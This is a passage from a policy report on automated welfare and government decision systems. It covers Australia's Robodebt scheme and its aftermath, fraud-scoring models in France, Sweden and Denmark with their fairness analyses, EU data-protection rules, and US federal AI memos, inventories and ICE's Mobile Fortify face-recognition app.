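By January 2017, newspapers and welfare groups were criticising averaging, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. In February the ombudsman's office asked Social Services for its legal advice on averaging. The department withheld the 2014 advice, and the Royal Commission concluded that Wilson had decided this (Government News' *DSS public servants involved in deception of ombudsman*).

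Human Services still had no legal advice of its own on the scheme. Its acting head had requested it in January, but the Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on the advice because she was concerned the ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

The inquiry failed partly because of the ombudsman's own decisions, not only because the office was deceived. The acting ombudsman, Richard Glenn, left legality out of the 2017 report and did not recommend outside legal advice. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public*, the Royal Commission found that the report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". An ombudsman can only make recommendations, so the office's main power was to state publicly that the debts might be illegal. By not doing so, it left the scheme better protected, because ministers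 could now cite an independent review.

The human services minister, Alan Tudge, used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor, but he did not order a review of the scheme's basic features.

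### The 2019 court case

A federal court could settle the legal question in public, but few people on benefits can afford to sue over a few thousand dollars. The government could also end a case early by cancelling the debt. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, the department recalculated her debt as zero.

The same service then represented Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November the government announced that it would stop relying on averages alone, then conceded Amato's case. The Federal Court declared her debt invalid. Legal aid lawyers had changed the government's practice in less than a year, after hundreds of tribunal decisions had failed to do so, mainly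 because the government now had to defend averaging in open court.

### Refunds and settlements

The unlawful debts came to at least $1.763 billion, or about $4,100 per person, according to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

| | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts the government unlawfully claimed | At least $1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
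| Money it collected | About $751 million | About 381,000 |
| First settlement, approved in 2021 | About $112 million | People who had paid averaged debts |
| Second settlement, agreed in 2025 | Up to $475 million, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs | About 125,000 registered |

In 2020 the government reduced all averaged debts to zero and agreed to refund what it had collected. The second settlement followed because the Royal Commission published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. The documents allowed the lawyers to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility.

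The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. Most people who had repaid money can choose a fixed $1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which may bring more but requires evidence of their losses. Relatives can also claim if they developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a Robodebt contributed to. Beach expected the last payments by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

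Robodebt was meant to save money, but The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts its total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. This figure appears to include about $1 billion in cancelled debts that the government had never collected. Without them, the refunds and settlements come to about $1.4 billion.

### Findings about officials

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards for government employees, found that Campbell had breached the code of conduct 12 times. Renée Leon succeeded Campbell in 2017 and raised doubts about the scheme's legality in 2018. The commission found that Leon had breached the code 13 times, partly by delaying advice to the minister.

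The Royal Commission had also referred six people, including Morrison and Campbell, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026 that body found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017 (National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corruption and attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments (SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*).

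The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because it did not have enough admissible evidence. They made some of their key admissions during the commission's own investigation, and prosecutors may not use those in a criminal trial.

### A scheme without an exemption

Welfare law applied to Robodebt from the first day, with no grace period, waiver or exclusion, and the government broke that law. The case is therefore evidence about concealed illegality and weak enforcement. It cannot show that a later deadline for complying with AI rules causes harm.

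Robodebt weakens one argument for long deadlines, which is that older law will protect people in the meantime. The scheme lasted more than four years even though Australia had a clear legal rule, free legal advice inside government, a tribunal that often applied the rule correctly and an ombudsman who asked for the right document.

AI rules might not have done much better. Even if a law like the EU's AI Act had covered Robodebt's fixed rules, the testing it required would have produced results much like those Human Services already had in 2014 and ignored. Disclosing the averaging method would not have been enough either, since critics had worked it out by the end of 2016. But the critics did not have the 2014 legal advice or the tribunal's rulings, and nobody outside the government who saw the problem could order the department to stop.

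The Royal Commission recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions and consider creating a body to audit them. In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation (*NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

Legislators have since replaced the tribunal. Since October 2024, its successor has had to publish decisions with important legal conclusions and report systemic problems to ministers. It can also compel a department to attend a hearing. Kyrou believes these changes would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017, more than two and a half years before the scheme ended, but concedes that the department could have avoided a ruling by offering to settle the case.

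## Welfare fraud scoring in France, Sweden and Denmark

Robodebt ended before the AI Act existed, but France, Sweden and Denmark were all scoring benefit recipients for likely errors or fraud when the Act entered into force in August 2024. Their systems have since taken different paths:

| | What the system does | Status | Does the 2 August 2030 deadline apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Selects family-benefit files for checks | New model in use since January 2026 | Yes, unless a significant redesign after the requirements start brings compliance forward |
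| Sweden | Selected parents who claimed a benefit for days spent caring for a sick child | Withdrawn in summer 2025 | Not while it is out of use |
| Denmark | Selects recipients of various benefits for fraud investigations | In use in November 2024 | Yes, for models still in use, unless the ban on social scoring covers them |

The last column assumes that the systems are high-risk. An agency would have a weak case for disputing this on the grounds that its model only picks files and an official then judges eligibility. The checks exist to find money to reclaim, and a system that profiles people cannot use the exemption for preparatory tasks.

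### France's new model

Cnaf, France's national family benefits fund, pays 13.8 million households, which include almost half the population. Its algorithm gives every household a score from 0 to 1 each month, according to *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group that is suing to stop the scoring. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), also by the group, lists low income, unemployment, and receipt of the minimum income or disability benefits among the factors that raised a score.

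Cnaf introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its source code. Cnaf uses the model to find households it has probably overpaid by more than €600 over six months. The model uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method that gives each characteristic a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability. According to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the agency chose this method because staff can see how much each characteristic contributes.

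The code contains two versions, one with 17 variables for periods before France introduced pre-filled income declarations in March 2025 and one with 11 for later periods. Both include the household's income relative to the minimum wage, whether the adults work, the average amount of benefits received, and how often the household has moved on and off the minimum income. The newer version also measures how often, and by how much, people lower the pre-filled income figures.

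Cnaf left out nationality, gender and address to reduce the risk of discrimination. It also left out data on logins and earlier checks. It kept economic circumstances because it considers them unavoidable. Income does affect entitlement, and people with unstable incomes have more to report and so more chances to make a mistake. But both versions of the model also use whether a guardian manages the household's file. Guardianship can be a proxy for disability, so the model could still discriminate without the most obviously sensitive variables.

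Anyone can use the published weights to calculate how much a change of circumstances alters a score. Calculating how often the model wrongly flags people under guardianship also requires the results of checks.

The algorithm selected about 160,000, or 6.5%, of the 2.5 million checks that Cnaf staff carried out on documents or in person in 2024. Cnaf emphasises that the algorithm selects less than 1% of all its checks, but most of the 31.5 million checks that year were automatic comparisons of records. Cnaf later reported detecting more than €508.8 million in fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024, but that total covers every method of detection and does not show how much the scores contributed.

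The grace period may exempt Cnaf from the high-risk requirements until August 2030, but the agency has already published more about how its model works than the Act's public register will require. This suggests that a welfare agency can disclose the variables its model uses without four more years to prepare.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, challenged the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. They had asked Cnaf to stop, and La Quadrature du Net dates Cnaf's implicit refusal to 16 September 2024. The organisations argue that the system processes far too much personal data and discriminates against disadvantaged people. Ten more joined in January 2026, and the coalition wants the court to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice.

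La Quadrature du Net says that the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, confirmed the discrimination in an opinion sent to the court in October 2025, and that an internal Cnaf study from the same year recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. Both descriptions come from the claimants, but an agency can less easily dismiss its own study than a campaigner's analysis.

The refusal being challenged concerned the 2018 model, but the published code is for the model that replaced it. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the internal study examined both models. The group requested the older code on 28 January 2026 and had received no answer when it filed its observations in February.

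The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026, but there appears to have been no ruling by early December. Even if the court rules against the 2018 model, Cnaf might still be able to argue that its new model uses different variables and has better safeguards.

### How a score can be unfair to honest people

People can disagree about whether such a model discriminates because there are several ways to measure fairness. Suppose an agency scores 100 people with steady earnings and 100 with irregular earnings, and ten people in each group made a mistake in their claim. The model treats irregular earnings as a warning sign.

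| | Steady earnings | Irregular earnings |
|---|---|---|
| People with a mistake | 10 | 10 |
| People without a mistake | 90 | 90 |
| People flagged | 12 | 36 |
| Flagged people with a mistake | 3 | 9 |
| Flagged people without a mistake | 9 | 27 |
| False positive rate | 9 ÷ 90 = 10% | 27 ÷ 90 = 30% |
| Precision | 3 ÷ 12 = 25% | 9 ÷ 36 = 25% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a mistake whom the model flags. People with irregular earnings and people with steady earnings make mistakes equally often, but among those who make none, people with irregular earnings are three times as likely to face an investigation.

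Precision, the share of flags that turn out to be right, is the same for both groups. An official who looks only at precision would therefore not notice that the model misses seven of the ten mistakes among steady earners but only one among irregular earners.

### What the Swedish data showed

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, introduced machine-learning risk scores in 2013. In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an analysis of the model for temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who miss work to look after a sick child.

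The dataset covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model selected 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The random sample made the analysis possible because it gave an estimate of how often each group made mistakes that was unaffected by the model's selection.

Lighthouse Reports tested the results against six definitions of fairness. Three of them give these comparisons:

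| Group | Likelihood of selection | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | More than 1.5 times as high | More than 1.7 times as high | Lower; men's was 1.08 times as high |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish background | Almost 2.5 times as high | 2.4 times as high | 1.20 times as high |
| No university degree, compared with a degree | More than 3.3 times as high | More than 3 times as high | 1.19 times as high |
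| Income below the median, compared with above | Almost 3 times as high | More than 3 times as high | 1.09 times as high |

The result for women is the clearest. In the random sample they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often, and the women it selected were less likely than the men to have made a mistake. For the other three groups the measures conflict. Selected people with a foreign background were more likely than the other people selected to have made a mistake, so the agency could say that it was finding real mistakes. But these groups made up a larger share of the people selected than of the people in the random sample who had made mistakes, so their mistakes do not fully explain the extra investigations.

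The model selected only about one in 190 of the parents who applied that year, so the risk to any one parent was small. The data are also old. They were broken down by one characteristic at a time, so the journalists could not check whether, for example, women with a foreign background fared worst of all.

The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that selection is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision, and that its models are more accurate than random selection. The first claim is hard to accept because Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes parents who could not cover basic costs while investigators with wide powers examined their claims and the agency withheld their money.

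The agency also defined fraud loosely. It checked a random sample of applications and counted any with two or more wrongly paid days as fraudulent, without finding out whether the parent had meant to cheat. By that definition, almost a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a threshold of four days, the share would have been just over 6%.

### A fairness test that lets large differences pass

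After an official inspectorate criticised the model in 2018, the agency designed its own fairness test. The agency first compares a group's share of the people the model selects with the group's share of a random sample. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. If a group fails, the agency compares the group's share of all selections with its share of the correct ones, and accepts a difference of up to 10 percentage points. If the group fails again, the agency's lawyers decide whether to use the model anyway.

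The imaginary model above would need no adjustment under this test. Irregular earners make up half the population and three-quarters of those flagged, which is within the limits. Steady earners go from half the population to a quarter of those flagged, which fails the first step, but they pass the second because they also account for a quarter of the correct flags. Neither step measures how often the model flags honest people. The real model also passed when Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the same test.

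### Why Sweden withdrew the model

The Swedish system had drawn warnings for years. A government committee on privacy called the practice "citizen profiling" in 2016, the inspectorate found unequal treatment in 2018, and the agency's own data protection officer questioned its legality in 2020. In February 2025, after the newspaper investigation, the responsible minister told parliament that the AI Act would start to apply in August 2026, 18 months later, and that the minister assumed the agency was applying existing law correctly (Riksdagen (2025)).

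The Swedish data-protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into the welfare agency on 19 June 2025. IMY's *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) cites the Lighthouse Reports article as one reason. IMY required the agency to say what data it used, how any AI system worked and whether it had assessed the risks. On 5 September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier.

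IMY closed the case on 18 November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. The reasons given in IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) are that the processing had ended and the agency had no current plans to resume it. The model had been in use for about twelve years, and parents whom it had wrongly selected got no finding they could rely on, though a regulator with limited staff may reasonably move on once a risk is gone. The Dutch regulator, by contrast, fined the finance minister for the childcare benefits model after the tax authority had stopped using it.

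The agency gave a different reason for the withdrawal. It told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*) that it had stopped using the profile so that it could assess whether the profile complied with the AI Act. If so, the Act influenced a public authority about five years before the authority would have had to comply. The timing suggests that the inquiry also mattered, and citing the Act allowed the agency to avoid conceding a breach of current law.

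The agency added that it did not plan to bring the model back because employers now send it data on absences. It can easily check a parent's claim for a sick day if the employer has reported the absence. Both Sweden and France have found a way to prevent some mistakes instead of predicting who will make them.

Sweden's Försäkringskassan still uses data-driven methods for various types of checks, according to its 2026 report to the government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*. A government inquiry has proposed that the agency develop its use of data further. In its *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro*, the Swedish human-rights institute (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter) supported the aim but warned of poor transparency and discriminatory results. A new high-risk model would benefit from the grace period only if the agency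 introduced it before December 2027.

### Denmark's fraud models

Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays most Danish benefits, relies on a pension institution, ATP, to run its fraud control. WIRED reported that the head of its data unit increased the number of state databases it could use from three to nine. They cover taxes, homes, cars, relationships, employers, travel and citizenship.

Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes a Danish system of up to 60 models used to detect welfare fraud. One, called "Really Single", is used to find people who claim benefits as single parents or single pensioners but may live with a partner. Its inputs include living arrangements that the welfare authority regards as unusual. Another, "Model Abroad", is used to find people with strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area who may have left Denmark while still receiving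 benefits.

Both models look for signs of a partner or a move abroad, either of which can end entitlement, but innocent people can show the same signs. For example, several generations of a migrant family may live together, and a disabled person may live apart from a spouse because of care needs. Amnesty concluded that the models risk discriminating against migrants, refugees, disabled people and people on low incomes.

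Amnesty's conclusion is about risk, because it could not measure the models' results. It received redacted documents and partial access to four models, but the authority refused full access to code and data and declined a joint audit. NNIT, which helped develop the system, cited confidentiality when Amnesty asked about its contracts, according to the investigative journalism network GIJN. Without the outcomes of investigations for each group, outsiders could not calculate false positive rates like the Swedish ones.

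Amnesty International suggested that the Danish system amounts to social scoring, which the AI Act bans. The Danish authority rejected this and said its use of data has a legal basis. If Amnesty is right, the August 2030 deadline is irrelevant and the authority must stop using the system now. But checking a person's address is not obviously disproportionate or unrelated to a benefit that depends on where they live. Amnesty's case would be stronger against a model that treats foreign ties in themselves as suspicious.

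### What data-protection law lets people demand

Article 22 of the GDPR allows significant, fully automated decisions about a person only if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them, or a law with suitable safeguards permits them. The person is then entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

*Décisions automatisées*, from the French data-protection authority CNIL, announces a penalty of almost €825 million against Uber under this rule for automated decisions. Welfare agencies can argue that an official makes the final decision, although the SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) weakened that defence.

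In that case, a lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

According to the German court that referred the dispute, however, a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. Because the lender relied on the score so heavily, the EU Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, since the lender had never seen the calculation and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

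To use this reasoning against a welfare agency, a claimant has to show two things. The first is that officials usually follow the score. Cnaf says that its inspectors also consider other information and practical matters, such as planning a round of home visits. The best evidence would be how often they leave a high-scoring household alone, because if they almost never do, their involvement is a formality. Before the new model's launch, members of Cnaf's own ethics committee cited SCHUFA and warned that a decisive score might count as an automated decision despite human involvement, according to Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025).

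The claimant must also show that selection has a significant effect. A request for one payslip probably doesn't, a home inspection might, and a suspended payment very likely does. The Swedish agency's reply to journalists that an investigation is no disadvantage therefore also had legal value. IMY could have tested this claim but closed the case without doing so.

If an official actually weighs each file, Article 22 does not apply, and the person is no longer guaranteed an explanation of the system's logic. They can still request a copy of their data, correct errors, object to the processing and complain to the regulator, though national law may restrict these rights to protect inspections. Nobody can prove discrimination from their own file alone, because that requires a comparison with other people's files.

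French law goes a little further and has, since 2016, required authorities to tell people when an algorithm has contributed to a decision about them. But a missing notice voids only fully automated decisions, and an MP complained in a question published by the Assemblée nationale that the family-benefits offices did not appear to give the notice at all. The wider right to information about public algorithms has little effect in practice, according to *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, an empirical study from 2025.

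The AI Act would close part of this gap, because its right to an explanation applies even when an official makes the decision. If a French inspector cut someone's benefit after a high score, that person could ask what part the score had played without first proving that the inspector had merely followed it. For systems covered by the grace period, that right may not be available until August 2030, and the GDPR does not provide a substitute.

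### Access for outside auditors

A full audit of a scoring model needs both its code and a record of which flagged people had actually made mistakes. In its earlier French investigation, Lighthouse Reports had runnable code but no such record. In Sweden it had the outcomes but neither the code nor the list of variables, so it could measure the unequal results but not identify what in the model had caused them.

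Försäkringskassan refused almost every request from the journalists for three years, including one for figures it had already published in its annual reports. Asked whether the agency should be more open, Anders Viseth, who oversaw the algorithm, answered, "I don't think we need to be." The journalists got the Swedish dataset only because the inspectorate that made the 2018 criticism also held a copy and released it.

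The agency argued that fraudsters would use the information to avoid detection. That is plausible for a precise list of warning signs, although Cnaf has published its model's variables and weights and continues to use the model. It is much less plausible for error rates, because a mother cannot evade a check by learning that the model wrongly selects women more often than men.

The AI Act gives inspectors and equality bodies access to documentation, but journalists and researchers will mostly have to rely on the public register, where agencies do not have to publish error rates for each group. For those figures, they will still depend on freedom-of-information laws or on agencies that choose to release them.

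## Deadlines and waivers for United States federal agencies

United States federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year, so in principle the public can learn that a system exists without a leak or a lawsuit. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the safeguards for those systems by memorandum. Its deadlines are much shorter than the EU's, and an agency that cannot meet a requirement may waive it for a particular system if it gives a reason. Agencies hardly used waivers for the latest deadline, in April 2026. Some complied, while others missed the deadline or decided that their systems were not risky enough to be covered.

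### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

OMB set its first minimum practices in March 2024, in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). The memo, known as M-24-10, covered AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had to bring both new and existing systems into compliance by 1 December 2024 or stop using them.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the memo in January 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that this did not undo what agencies had already done under the order. OMB's new director replaced the memo itself on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

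| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Extensions | Up to one year, from OMB, with no renewal | None |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer |
| Who may decide that a listed use is not covered | The chief AI officer, after a risk assessment, with a report to OMB within 30 days | An agency official, in writing; OMB can ask to see the decision |
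| Who may grant a waiver | The chief AI officer, with a report to OMB within 30 days | The same |
| Publication | A summary of each waiver and each decision that a listed use is not covered | The same |
| Non-compliant systems | The agency must stop using them | The same |

Both memos require agencies to test a covered system, assess its impact, monitor it and train the staff who use it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Under the 2025 memo, an official must also sign to accept the risk, which makes it easier to find out later who approved the system.

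The 2025 memo dropped some protections against discrimination. Under M-24-10, an agency had to measure whether a rights-impacting system worked worse for some demographic groups and reduce harmful differences. Such a test could have revealed the unequal error rates in Sweden's parental-benefit model. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system for decisions. The 2025 memo requires agencies to describe any data on protected groups and their plans to prevent unlawful discrimination, but does not expressly require them to compare results between groups.

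The memo's definition of AI also excludes software that follows only human-written rules. It would therefore not cover a scheme like Robodebt, but it would cover a simple statistical model like the one France uses for family benefits.

The new deadline was sixteen months later than the old one. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, pointed out that agencies had been working on largely similar requirements since March 2024. Any extension under the first memo would have expired by December 2025, but the new memo gave every agency until April 2026 without having to apply.

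### Which uses count as high-impact

Under Vought's memo, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects things such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. The memo lists uses presumed to be high-impact, including facial recognition by the police, risk assessments of foreign nationals and benefit fraud detection.

Agencies reported 110 uses for 2025 that were on this list but which they had decided were not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be easier to ask whether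 the AI is part of the decision-making at all.

Friedler's test would be clearer, but it would also cover many minor tools. Agencies could instead apply the existing test more strictly. The memo refers to "a" principal basis, not "the" principal basis, so a system can qualify even if an official also relies on other evidence. Under the memo, human oversight does not rule out a high-impact classification.

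Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 AI uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the uses that agencies had labeled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, they labeled 175 high-impact in 2025 and 32 not high-impact. Nine of those 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies labeled eight other uses high-impact for the first time.

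In 2025, agencies classified 445 of more than 3,600 AI uses (12.3%) as high-impact, compared with 16.5% in the riskier categories a year earlier. Part of this fall comes from NASA, whose reported uses rose from 18 to 425 after it began to include research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

Reclassification began before the 2025 memo. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) initially labelled 33% of its uses as affecting rights or safety in 2024, then downgraded several immigration tools. General advice may also shrink the high-impact category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact. OMB's own list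 of high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening and hiring.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had a lot left to do before the deadline. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems listed as in use in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An agency may have tested a system without recording the test in the inventory, so the figure is a better measure of missing disclosure than of missing safeguards.

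FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply by 3 April (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

The Department of Veterans Affairs provided the best evidence that a deadline can work. It had reported 215 high-impact AI uses, nearly half the government's total, according to Government Executive (2026). By April it had filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 that were in operation, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies. It had also retired four systems or returned them to an earlier stage. The department wrote these entries itself, but an auditor can check them.

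Other agencies had unfinished work. NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department retired one high-impact system and listed no appeal process for the other two. The Environmental Protection Agency's only high-impact system in operation did not yet meet all the requirements.

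Some agencies removed the high-impact label from AI systems, including a records-management system at the Environmental Protection Agency and two Microsoft Copilot tools at a Department of Energy national laboratory. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely used to make decisions about people. But they came around the deadline, and they ended the agencies' duty to document safeguards for these tools.

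The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not published updates when FedScoop reported on the deadline. A partial government shutdown had affected Homeland Security for more than 50 days, though the department had known the deadline for a year.

The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver. It had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not classify the tool as high-impact. Most agencies did not mention waivers. The memo requires agencies to state publicly if they have none, so it is unclear whether these agencies had granted no waivers or had failed to report them.

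The small number of waivers probably does not mean that nearly every agency could comply. A waiver requires a decision by the chief AI officer, a report to OMB and a new certification every year. But an ordinary official can declare, with a written explanation, that a system is not high-impact, and then none of the minimum practices apply. An agency that wants to avoid the requirements therefore has little reason to ask for a waiver.

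### The Homeland Security inventory

DHS published its update in late July, almost four months after the deadline. The update filled in most of the missing information on safeguards for the department's more than 50 high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). But it was unclear which safeguards were in place in April, when the department should have stopped using any system without them.

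Several changes reduced what the public could see. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency within DHS, downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the information about its safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, reclassified its licence-plate reader as a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2025, and also deleted the information about its safeguards. Pilots are exempt only if they are limited in scale and duration, and agencies must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

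The update also showed that ICE had been using a high-impact translation tool since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. A translation error could lead an official to misunderstand what someone said in an immigration interview.

ICE retired two high-impact systems. One, Hurricane Score, had rated people awaiting immigration proceedings from one to five on their risk of absconding since 2019. The other screened job applicants' résumés. The deadline may have contributed to these decisions, but the inventory is not proof of that. Wirtschafter guessed that ICE retired Hurricane Score because it was not useful enough.

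### Auditors and inspectors general

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, can check whether inventories are complete. So can the inspectors general who investigate many agencies from within. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2023, and this growth is making it harder to check each one by hand.

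The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports loans to small companies, had reported no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported in September that the agency's inspector general had found a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans that was missing from its inventory. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list supports that view because it includes both loans and the detection of fraud against government services.

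The SBA had also not convened its AI governance board or finished its AI strategy. It had published its first inventory in March 2026, two months late, and the GAO had criticised its reporting in May. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which were to remain open until it showed that it had carried them out. An inspector general can thus find a system that is missing from a register, but only by investigating the agency, and the resulting recommendations do not by themselves stop the agency from using the system.

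### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration agents use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. ICE was using it by June 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported on leaked emails about it. The app searches government databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Agents have scanned protesters as well as people they suspect of being in the country illegally.

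DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* listed the app as deployed and high-impact. FedScoop reported that the January 2026 entry also showed ICE was still working on the impact assessment and had not identified the app's potential impacts. OMB's memo requires an assessment before deployment, but it gave agencies until April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place, so in effect even a new system had a grace period. ICE used the app on people for at least seven months without a completed assessment.

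DHS justifies the app in the inventory by saying that officers in the field often have limited information and would otherwise have to search several systems. The app lets them identify people faster, which DHS says also helps protect victims. These are real benefits, but an impact assessment is supposed to compare them with the risks.

Privacy law already required some scrutiny. In EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), advocacy groups complained that ICE had not carried out a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. ICE maintains that a 2019 assessment of one of its enforcement databases covers the app. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* objects that the 2019 assessment deals with the biometrics of people ICE already knows, not strangers whom agents stop in the street. The objection is persuasive because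 scanning strangers creates a risk outside the older assessment's scope.

DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those that match nobody and those of American citizens. The ACLU of Maine, a civil-liberties group, also criticises ICE and CBP for treating a match as "definitive".

The size of the databases makes that risky. If the software confused two different people only once in ten million comparisons, a search of 1.2 billion images would still produce about 120 false matches. The real number could be much lower, because the app may search fewer images and show agents only the best matches. Poor light or a partly covered face could make the results worse. Testing under field conditions would measure these effects.

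Illinois and Chicago sued DHS on 12 January 2026 over its immigration operations, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* lists the case as ongoing. The complaint describes agents who scanned a teenager without identification and a man who told them he was American, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. Illinois argues that DHS is building a biometric register without warrants, consent or individual suspicion. *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) describes Border Patrol agents using the technology on teenagers outside a high school. These incidents are evidence of how freely agents used facial recognition, but not of how often the app misidentified people.

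It is unclear whether ICE finished the impact assessment by 3 April. The agency kept using the app, and in June it wanted to give its facial-recognition technology to thousands of local police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). CBP had already released a related app for local police who help with immigration enforcement. This app tells the officer either to contact ICE or to let the person go, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

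A timely assessment would have required ICE to document the app's error rates and likely effects on citizens before agents relied on it. Agents might still have scanned teenagers or protesters, because ICE's own officials would have decided whether the risk was acceptable. Limits on whom agents may scan and how long DHS may keep the images would have to come from privacy and constitutional law.

### The limits of rules by memorandum

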